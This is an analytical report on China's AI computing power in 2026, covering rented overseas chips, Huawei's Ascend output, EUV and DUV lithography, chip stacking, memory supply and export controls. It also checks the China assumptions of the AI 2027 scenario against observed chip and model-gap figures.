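Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent most of the chips it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as they stayed outside China. Neither the smuggling estimates nor the counts of Chinese-owned chips include these rented chips.

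Chinese companies may rent a large amount of computing power abroad. ByteDance is the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, according to SemiAnalysis, and their largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, was on course to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s in the summer of 2026. At 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per B300, the cluster would have 625,000 H100e, about 70% of what Huawei makes in a year.

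On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on such arrangements that took effect immediately. Data centers abroad that serve companies from China and other restricted countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Johnson reports that companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get them. The rule sets a threshold of 12 million points of total processing performance for some kinds of access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than are in a cluster for training a leading model.

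Reports differ on how strict the rule is. Technopolis News describes it as barring advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers, while ABC News stresses disclosure and licensing. If the stricter reading is right, Chinese companies could lose more computing power in Southeast Asia than they gained from all the H200s. It is too early to know how many contracts will end.

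### How a forecast for 2026 turned out

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier smuggling estimate for the Center for a New American Security, forecast how China would acquire its AI chips in 2026. He expected the total to equal 320,000 B300s, or about 800,000 H100e, not counting rented capacity. The table compares his forecast with the estimates above.

| Source of chips | Share in the forecast | Forecast, H100e | Estimate for 2026, H100e |
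|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 60% | 480,000 | about 96,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 25% | 200,000 | up to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through front companies | 15% | 120,000 | unknown (480,000 smuggled in 2025) |

Grunewald's forecast of the total was about right, but he badly misjudged how much would come from each source. Ascends and H200s together come to almost a million H100e, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring the total to about 1.5 million, the top of his 90% range. Legal imports were a fifth of what he expected, while Ascend production was up to four times what he expected. Some 910Cs contain TSMC dies and belong in his third row, but even without any 910Cs, Huawei's output would be more than two and a half times his forecast.

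Grunewald's H200 forecast was wrong because Beijing refused chips that Washington had approved, a political decision that no model of factories would have predicted. His error on Ascend is more informative. He correctly expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, but Huawei got around part of the shortage with the 950PR, which provides over 40% of the year's Ascend computing power.

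### China's share of the world's stock

The best current figure is still Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. Epoch based it on customs records and estimates of Chinese production, and counted chips by location rather than owner.

Counting by owner gives a lower number, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That count leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it also credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. The smuggled 660,000 H100e were about 3% of the world's stock at the time, and adding them raises China's share to between 8% and 9%. The two methods agree quite well once both include smuggling.

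| What the share covers | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | just over 5% |
| The same, with smuggled ones | End of 2025 | 8–9% |
| All chips that ended up in China since 2022 | October 2026 | about 10% |
| New computing power during 2026 (rough estimate) | 2026 | 3.5–5.5% |

The last row compares China's additions with Nvidia's 23 million H100e plus Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. China adds about 1 million H100e without smuggling, or 1.5 million if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That quarter's shipments have more than twice the computing power of a year's Ascends. Including the other Chinese designers would raise China's share slightly, while including the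 missing American and other chips would lower it.

China's share of the world's total AI computing power is probably falling, because its share of new chips is well below its share of existing ones. To keep that share at 10% in 2026, smugglers would have had to bring in about 1.7 million H100e, more than three times as much as in 2025. China's own stock is still growing quickly. It was about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, and adding 1 to 1.5 million in a year increases it by 50 to 80%.

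### Horinger

Huawei's Ascend data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e of computing power and draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100e, which is more computing power than all the Ascends that Huawei will make in 2026.

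Epoch AI tracks the Horinger site with satellite images. Colored smears on the cooling towers show that the fans are turning, and water vapor above them suggests that the machines inside are giving off heat. Epoch AI estimates each building's power from its cooling equipment and combines this with company statements about the chips to estimate computing capacity. It estimates that Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and should reach 104,000 by the end of the year when another building opens.

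The building planned after that is due to open in early 2028 and has room for 100,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the space will be in use. The building would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3,600 watts per H100e, compared with 2,100 in the existing buildings, which use the older 910B and 910C. The 950DT would compare better at 4-bit precision.

China trails America by about 14 to 1 in this comparison of single sites, but by only about 7 to 1 in total computing power. If Horinger is typical of the largest Chinese sites, China's chips are more scattered than America's, which makes it harder to train a very large model.

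### Signs of unmet demand

Huawei's 60% price increase for the 950DT suggests that customers want more chips than the company can make, although part of the increase covers the higher cost of memory. Resale prices are clearer evidence of a shortage. Smuggled Nvidia chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, even without a normal warranty or official support.

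DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a one-gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Huawei couldn't supply a site that size from stock. If each chip uses as much power as Epoch AI expects in Horinger's next building, 160,000 chips would use less than 300 megawatts, leaving most of the site empty.

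American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones do, and McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get the chips. But China's six leading AI companies also have less revenue, earning only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they wanted, they would surely buy more than they do now, but probably not seven times as many.

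## What could close the gap after 2028

Until 2028, Huawei's plans depend on bigger packages of silicon that SMIC can already make, and on Chinese factories producing more memory. To go much further, China would need its own EUV machines, a way to stack logic that partly makes up for not having them, or a far larger memory industry.

### Why EUV machines are hard to build

Almost every material absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, including air and glass, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Because no lamp can produce EUV light, ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off the light. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the company's newest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second.

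Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers but reflects only about 70% of the light, so if the light bounces off ten mirrors, less than 3% reaches the wafer. Zeiss of Germany is the only supplier of some of these mirrors. If one of them were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be no bigger than a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

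The stage, the table that carries the wafer, has to move it into place for almost 100 exposures. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* describes stages that float on magnets and accelerate at up to 7 g, while sensors measure their position to within 60 picometers, which is smaller than a silicon atom.

A dim light source slows the whole machine because each exposure takes longer. ASML's source produced 1 watt in 2010 and did not reach 250 watts until 2018, which was enough to print 125 wafers an hour and start volume production. In April 2025 the company demonstrated 1,000 watts.

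### The Chinese prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people close to the project, that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* retells the story. The team included former ASML engineers, who worked from ASML's designs and used parts from its older machines. The prototype fills most of a factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and its optics were well short of Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

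The main public news since then is an EUV light source that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90% of its components are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production.

If printing speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt machine could expose about 7.5 wafers an hour. Running nonstop, it could make 5,400 exposures a month. At ten EUV layers per wafer, that is 540 finished wafers, compared with 9,000 for a 250-watt machine. China might still think such a machine worth having, since it already accepts high costs and low yields at SMIC. But it would need about a hundred of them to match the 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that some analysts estimate SMIC can already make at 7 nm.

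South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) see a political motive behind the publicity. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. He also says China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he hasn't heard of anyone using it in mass production.

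### How long ASML took

ASML took 13 years to go from its first delivered prototypes to a product people could buy. The dates in the table come from *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), the company's own history. The last column assumes that the Shenzhen machine of 2025 corresponds to ASML's prototypes of 2006 and that China moves as fast as ASML did.

| Step | ASML | China at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
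| First prototypes | 2006 | 2025 |
| First full-size test chips | 2008 | 2027 |
| Pre-production machine at a chipmaker | 2010 | 2029 |
| First production machine | 2013 | 2032 |
| First products on sale | 2019 | 2038 |

The government's target of 2028 for working chips is not absurd, since ASML went from shipping prototypes to working chips in two years. It then took another eleven years for products containing such chips to go on sale. The comparison is slightly too favorable to China, because ASML already had suitable mirrors when it shipped its prototypes.

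Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, also start from ASML's record. They expect Chinese EUV machines to enter large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s, and they discuss why it could happen earlier or later. China can copy an approach that it knows works, and it has state funding. ASML had to choose between several kinds of light source and, according to heise online, almost ran out of money. AI might also help. ASML thinks AI could cut one simulation of its light source from 24 hours to seconds, and Chinese engineers could presumably do something similar.

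But an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, many of which China can't use. Chipmakers also need practice using the machines. Nine years passed between the first pre-production machine and the first product, partly because factories had to adapt their masks, coatings and design software. Better funding might not shorten that stage much.

The people building EUV machines have also tended to expect progress too soon. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's program, said that volume production would begin in 2006. In its 2009 roadmap (Stoeldraijer, 2009), ASML expected a machine to print 125 wafers an hour in 2012, a speed the company reached six years later.

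### Chinese DUV machines may matter sooner

SMIC already uses immersion DUV scanners. Making them in China would let the country build more 7 nm-class factories without Dutch export licenses, but it wouldn't make transistors smaller. In July 2026, a Reuters report carried by Euronext said that China had started producing these machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with 130 a year at ASML.

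Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Even 20 Chinese machines a year would replace less than half of those imports, and only if they worked as well. Low and colleagues expect domestic immersion machines to reach large-scale use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s. The July news came a month after their forecast and may suggest a somewhat earlier date, though producing a few machines is far from running a factory that depends on them. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to block the remaining imports. If it passes and allies cooperate, the speed of China's own DUV program will limit its AI chip production long before EUV becomes relevant.

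### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding divides a chip's logic between two or more layers of silicon, which Huawei then has to join. The solder bumps that join the layers of an HBM stack are too large and too far apart for this. Hybrid bonding does without solder:

1. The factory covers the face of each layer with tiny copper pads set in an insulator and polishes it almost perfectly flat.
2. It lines up the two faces and presses them together, so that the insulators stick.
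3. It heats them until the copper pads expand and fuse.

The connections are dense enough for designers to split a single block of logic between the layers. A signal that used to cross the die can then take a short path to the layer above. Shorter wires cause less delay and need fewer buffers, the amplifying circuits that take up space and power.

Huawei unveiled its logic-folding phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on September 7, 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Besides the 54% gain in density, Huawei claims 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top clock speed than its unstacked predecessor.

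A user can't have the last two gains together. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so the change in settings alone would cut power by about 39%, nearly the whole of the reported saving. Folding may well be responsible for that saving if shorter wires let the chip do the same work at a lower voltage. But that depends on Huawei's statement that the two chips performed equally, and Huawei took the measurements itself.

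It is also unclear how much logic the chip folds. In photographs, one of its layers appears to be mostly cache memory, which packs transistors tightly and so raises the density figure without adding arithmetic circuits. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* calls LogicFolding a new name for advanced packaging, and notes that stacked logic has found few uses in five decades because of its cost and heat. That history is a weaker argument against Huawei than against most companies, because Huawei can't wait for a denser process as TSMC's customers could.

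### From a phone chip to an AI chip

The first Ascend with folded logic, the 990, is due in 2030. Until then Huawei plans to practice on three more generations of phone chips. Phones are a good place to learn because Huawei sells tens of millions of them and their chips are small and run cool.

Die size matters because a defect in either layer can spoil the stack. At a defect density that lets 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks of those dies would work. The share would fall to about 12% for 400 mm² dies, the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950, and to between 1% and 2% for 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. With 400 mm² dies, Huawei could instead get 35 stacks from every 100 pairs of dies by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. That requires placing dies one at a time with great accuracy. The simpler method bonds two whole wafers, so some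 good dies end up bonded to defective ones.

Heat is the other difficulty. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds. When two layers of active logic are stacked, twice as much heat has to leave through the same area, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other. Designers may have to slow the chip down, which would cancel part of the gain.

Folding also doesn't increase the number of transistors SMIC makes. Two layers take twice as much silicon as one, so a factory with a fixed number of wafers gets half as many chips, or fewer after bonding losses. The technique could therefore narrow the gap per chip without much changing the gap in total output. It would help output mainly through shorter wires, which save power, and perhaps later through memory bonded directly on top of the logic. Bonding it there would help because memory now connects along the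 edges of a die, and doubling the length of each side quadruples the area but only doubles the edge.

Huawei expects the density of its phone chips to rise from 238 million transistors per square millimeter in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031, about the density it expects of a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of its present logic could hold at most about 310 million, so the jump needs a third layer, denser cells or both. According to TrendForce, Huawei plans for three or more layers over the next decade. If Nvidia's Feynman, expected in 2028, stacks two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class silicon, it should have over 500 million transistors per square millimeter, nearly four times as many as the unstacked Ascend 970 of the same year.

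Export controls restrict chip stacking less than lithography. China can buy the machines that align and bond the layers, though controls cover the equipment for filling the deep vertical connections that taller stacks need. Chinese buyers appear to be stocking up. At Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for placing and bonding individual dies, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Some of those machines surely went to other Chinese companies. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, already uses hybrid bonding in mass production, but its flash chips run cooler and tolerate more defects than AI processors do.

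### Eighteen times as much memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the route with the fewest technical unknowns, because CXMT mainly has to expand and improve production it has already begun. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030, 30% of them for HBM. Those 600,000 HBM wafers a month would be 18 times as many as Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, compared with Nvidia's expected output of nearly 100 million in 2028.

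The case assumes more DRAM wafers than other estimates, which put China's total capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month at the end of 2030. With that capacity and everything else the same, Huawei's output would fall to between 8 and 13 million H100e. Epoch AI also had to guess the speed of the Ascend 980, the chip it assumes Huawei will make in 2030. Huawei has since published a plan for the chip, with an 8-bit speed about 10% lower than the guess implies.

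With that much memory, logic would probably become the bottleneck. Twelve to 18 million H100e would take roughly 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. If Huawei's performance per transistor stays the same, each 980 needs about 4,600 mm² of logic, almost twelve dies the size of those in the 950. At 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC and its partners would have to supply between 57,000 and 86,000 wafers a month for this one chip, and about a third more if a quarter of the packages failed. China's target for all advanced wafers is 100,000 a month. More memory alone is therefore not enough to reach Epoch AI's figure, though better yields would ease the logic shortage considerably.

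Growing from under 1 million H100e in 2028 to 12 million or more in 2030 would still be remarkable, but whether it closes the gap depends on Nvidia. If Nvidia's output keeps doubling every year, as it roughly does in Epoch AI's forecast from 2026 to 2028, it would reach about 400 million H100e in 2030. Huawei's output would equal 3 to 4.5% of that, close to its share in 2026, but Huawei would no longer need stockpiled Korean memory to get there.

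Smuggling can't close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that smuggled memory worth over $40 billion, ten times China's own supply to Huawei, would bring Huawei's output in 2028 to only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could instead use more of the ordinary memory that it probably puts in the 950PR, but there is no sign of this in its published plans through 2029.

### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

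Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers with no alternative, which subsidies could not have done. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while it could order from Nvidia. Now China's best developers fix that software themselves. Beijing has since added its own protections. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that it told state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips, and concludes that the American policy backfired. James describes a rule that makes factories buy at least half the tools for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Even ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, grants that excessive restrictions may push Chinese companies to invest more in their own research, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He would like to keep selling older generations of machines to China, which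 would also benefit ASML financially.

Defenders reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The central government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and the city of Hefei began financing CXMT in 2016. The EUV project is a less clear example. Reuters' sources describe a six-year push, which would have begun around 2019. That was before the broad controls of 2022 but perhaps not before the first restriction on EUV, since the United States got the Netherlands to block an EUV sale to China that same year.

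Chinese factories have kept buying foreign tools whenever they could, which is better evidence for the defenders. China accounted for 42% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, and still for about 16% in the first half of 2026. An executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls local lithography tools "still a blank spot". Some of the buying was stockpiling provoked by the controls, so it overstates what China would have bought without them. But it does show that Chinese factories weren't ready to rely on Chinese scanners.

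Both camps are partly right, because they tend to discuss different controls. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how much Huawei can sell them. In 2026 Huawei couldn't meet the demand it already had, so a guaranteed market added few chips, whereas a few hundred thousand more stacks of HBM would have added many. For now, the controls on machines and memory almost certainly reduce Chinese production by more than the guaranteed market increases it. This fits SemiAnalysis's view that SMIC has kept shipping better chips, but in a more expensive and riskier way.

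The balance could change in the 2030s. Chinese toolmakers that get half of every new factory's orders will improve, and a working Chinese scanner would permanently weaken the controls. But if AI advances quickly in the meantime, the years of delay may be worth more than the lost monopoly. Beijing also turned away most H200s after Washington had approved them. If it is going to protect Huawei anyway, selling China more Nvidia chips would weaken Huawei less than critics of the controls hope.

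### When forecasters expect parity or independence

Most forecasts that give a date concern lithography. People who build or promote the Chinese machines mention dates around 2030, while outsiders mostly say the middle or late 2030s. The bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to match ASML's best machine this decade. The head of Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind in EUV (Rahmoune 2026, *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard*). The table omits the dates in *Why America Wins*, which range from the early to the late 2030s depending on American enforcement.

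| Forecaster | Made in | What happens | When | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | by 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 | Official target |
| People close to the project | 2025 | The same | 2030 | Inside knowledge |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | EUV light source on the market | 2029–2031 | Its own prototype |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | 2026 | All-Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV | by 2030 | Industry analysis |
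| Low and colleagues | 2026 | DUV machines in large-scale use at 7 nm | mid-2030s | ASML's history |
| Low and colleagues | 2026 | EUV machines in large-scale use | late 2030s | ASML's history |
| Fouquet of ASML | 2026 | China reaches today's leading chipmaking | 2036–2041 | "10 to 15 years behind" |
| Zeiss | 2026 | China reaches today's EUV | about 2041 | "About 15 years behind" |

Many of these forecasts can be true together. A prototype could print a working chip in 2030, count as "pre-commercial", and still be eight years from use in volume production. Low and colleagues note that ASML's own machines were in some sense pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

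The dates for ASML and Zeiss add the stated lag to 2026, which assumes that China needs as long as they did. Fouquet gave the same estimate of 10 to 15 years in 2024. If both estimates were precise, China did not narrow the gap with ASML in those two years. More likely, the figure is a rough estimate, and it comes from the head of the company that is ahead. Low and colleagues' forecast deserves more weight because they define what has to happen and explain how they reached the date, though they base it only on ASML's history.

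Epoch AI gives no date for parity in AI chips, but says Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. It thinks Huawei might eventually catch up by stacking logic better than Nvidia, closing the gap in software, getting access to a leading process and greatly expanding production. A Chinese EUV machine in the late 2030s would provide access to a leading process, but by then TSMC will have almost twenty years of experience with EUV.

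## The scenarios' assumptions checked against the record

For mid-2026, *AI 2027* came close on how much computing power Huawei would make and how far Chinese models would trail American ones. It was wrong about what the Chinese government would do, and most of its smaller errors on hardware were overestimates of what China would have. In the table, output, smuggling and imports cover the year from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and everything else is for mid-2026.

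| | Assumed | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation lag | about 3 years | 3 to 4 years, slightly more at 8 bits | Somewhat too short |
| Huawei's output in chips | 2 million | about 1.15 million | Too high, unless it counts dies |
| Huawei's output in H100e | 800,000 | about 730,000 | About right |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 H100e | about 480,000 H100e at the 2025 rate | About right, but very uncertain |
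| Legal imports | 250,000 H100e | very little | Too high |
| China's stock | 3 million H100e | 2.4 to 2.6 million H100e | Somewhat too high |
| China's share of the world's stock | 12% | 7 to 10% | Too high |
| One national datacenter | under construction, with almost half of China's computing power pooled | no sign of either | Wrong so far |
| Gap between models | about 6 months | 4 to 8 months | About right |

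In mid-2026 the Ascend closest to the H100 was still the 910C, which was equivalent to about 0.8 H100s and often used Taiwanese dies, so the lag was somewhat longer than three years. Legal imports were lower than assumed because Beijing turned away the H20. Chips from other Chinese designers, which Kokotajlo and colleagues left out of their total, probably made up much of that shortfall.

The national datacenter is the assumption furthest from the record. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 3% of China's computing power. In the story, the Centralized Development Zone has 2 million H100 equivalents by February 2027, about 25 times as much as Horinger.

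### Huawei's output

Nobody publishes Huawei's output for the year from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so it has to be estimated from annual figures. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026, and half of each adds up to 1.15 million. With the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimated, the 2025 chips were worth about 580,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 2026 chips should be worth 880,000 H100e, so half of each year's total adds up to about 730,000 H100e.

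If Kokotajlo and colleagues were counting finished chips, they overestimated the number by about 75% but rated each 910C at 0.4 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI's method gives (0.8). These two errors nearly canceled. If they were counting dies, as the value of 0.4 suggests, their estimate was nearly right, because 1.15 million chips contain about 2.2 million dies.

The even split is a rough assumption. Huawei began selling the 950PR only in March 2026, so the first half of the year may have contributed less than half of the year's output. If it contributed a third, the total falls to about 580,000 H100e. At the top of Epoch AI's range for 2026, the total would be nearly 1 million. The forecast of 800,000 is well within these two totals, but the data can't show that it was better than a forecast of 600,000 or 900,000.

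### Was 12% too generous?

China's share came out lower than 12% mainly because the rest of the world bought more chips than Dean expected. He forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million. They also imply that the world will add 27 or 28 million in 2026, which would multiply the stock by about 2.25, the same growth rate Dean assumed.

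At that pace the world had about 33 million H100e in mid-2026. China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025 and adds 1 to 1.5 million in 2026, so it had roughly 2.5 million by the middle of the year, or 7.5% of the world total. If China had owned the full 3 million that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, its share would have been 9%. So about three of the 4.5 percentage points of error come from the world stock being larger than expected, and the rest from China's being smaller.

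The error is smaller by other estimates. Epoch AI's direct estimate of China's share is about 10%. Just Security, an online legal journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave China 14% of high-end AI computing capacity and the United States 74%. In August 2026, the forecasters still thought 12% was reasonable, though they said they didn't have a good sense of how much computing capacity China had.

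The error is likely to grow quickly in 2027. The scenario puts China at 8.3 million H100e in August 2027 and 12 to 13 million in December. China should end 2026 with about 3 million. Even if it adds another 3 million in 2027, at least twice what it added in 2026, it will have about half of the scenario's December figure.

A falling share fits Anthropic's *2028* paper, which predicted that the gap in computing power would grow. *Europe 2031* instead forecasts a rising share, but that rise depends on a later shortage of extreme ultraviolet machines and could still happen.

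### How far behind Chinese models are

A gap in months can be measured backward or forward in time. The backward gap is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now matches, and the forward gap is how long China will need to match today's best American model. Most published figures are backward gaps.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, though this is a slightly different comparison.

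The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a larger gap. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best explain which models solved which tasks, assuming that

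chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. Its estimate differs from CAISI's mostly because the two included different tests. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, which leaves almost no room for a difference. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance instead of picking them by their results, which reduces the concern that a US agency would favor American models.

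CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. The commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that those tests didn't cover cybersecurity or serious mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found Kimi K3 significantly below the best models at cyber tasks.

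scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's gap with two indexes. One came from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The other was a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index.

| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | about 8 |
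| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |

The broader and unpublished tests are better evidence, because developers can tune their models for the public ones. Their estimates of the gap range from four to eight months, and the scenario assumed six. Comparing scores instead of dates makes the gap look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7%, but a few percent on a test can take months to make up.

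Comparisons of public models probably understate the gap, since American companies also have unreleased models. scaling01 estimated that Chinese companies would need nearly nine months, until around the start of 2027, to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic showed to selected partners in April 2026.

It is less clear which way the gap is moving. In January 2026, senior people at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said they had little chance of catching up and blamed the chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026), though one analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let in better Nvidia chips. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the four-month estimate, which came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may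 fall behind* (2026) was reporting that the gap might reach nine months. None of these figures is near the 12-to-24-month lead in the first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* twice. The grades measure the pace of real progress against the story, so a pace of 50% means a year of real time covers six months of the plot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put the pace at roughly 65%. That figure depends on the choice of average, since counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75%.

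In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the later one leaves out some older predictions, including those on computing power in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues called the six-month gap between models "basically right". They thought the four months suggested by Epoch AI's index was too low, since it would imply that a Chinese company already had a model as good as Mythos Preview.

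They counted the rest of the "Mid 2026" chapter as more of a miss. They said they weren't China experts but would probably have heard if Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. They also declined to grade the forecast of the largest Chinese company's computing power, because they had too little data. Their grade therefore supports the forecast about Chinese models much better than the one about Chinese chips.

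### Right for the wrong reasons?

Huawei hit the forecast with the help of TSMC dies and Korean memory. Of the 730,000 H100 equivalents it made in the year to mid-2026, only the 950PRs had Chinese logic dies and memory that was probably Chinese too. Even if Huawei made half of 2026's 950PRs before July, that half would be only about a quarter of the total.

This counts against Kokotajlo and colleagues' description of domestic chips as three years behind, but not against their forecast of the total, because they had counted on the TSMC dies. The 910C made that lag look about right, but many 910Cs weren't domestic. The 950, which is closer to being a Chinese chip, is further behind.

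It matters even more for 2027, when Dean expected Chinese factories to produce in large quantities. Those factories would first have to replace the foreign parts, and Chinese high-bandwidth memory is still scarce, so the match in 2026 is weak evidence that the later numbers will hold.

### Do chips decide how good the models are?

Chinese models are much less far behind than they should be if chips decided everything. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced computing power in 2024 and DeepSeek barely 1%. On that estimate, DeepSeek was months behind with a fifth to a tenth of OpenAI's computing power. China hasn't pooled its chips since then, and its share of computing power has probably fallen, yet its models are about as close as *AI 2027* expected.

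One reason is that Chinese companies use their computing power carefully. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, DeepSeek's was cheaper to use on five of seven tests. (That compares prices rather than costs, so DeepSeek may also have accepted a lower profit.)

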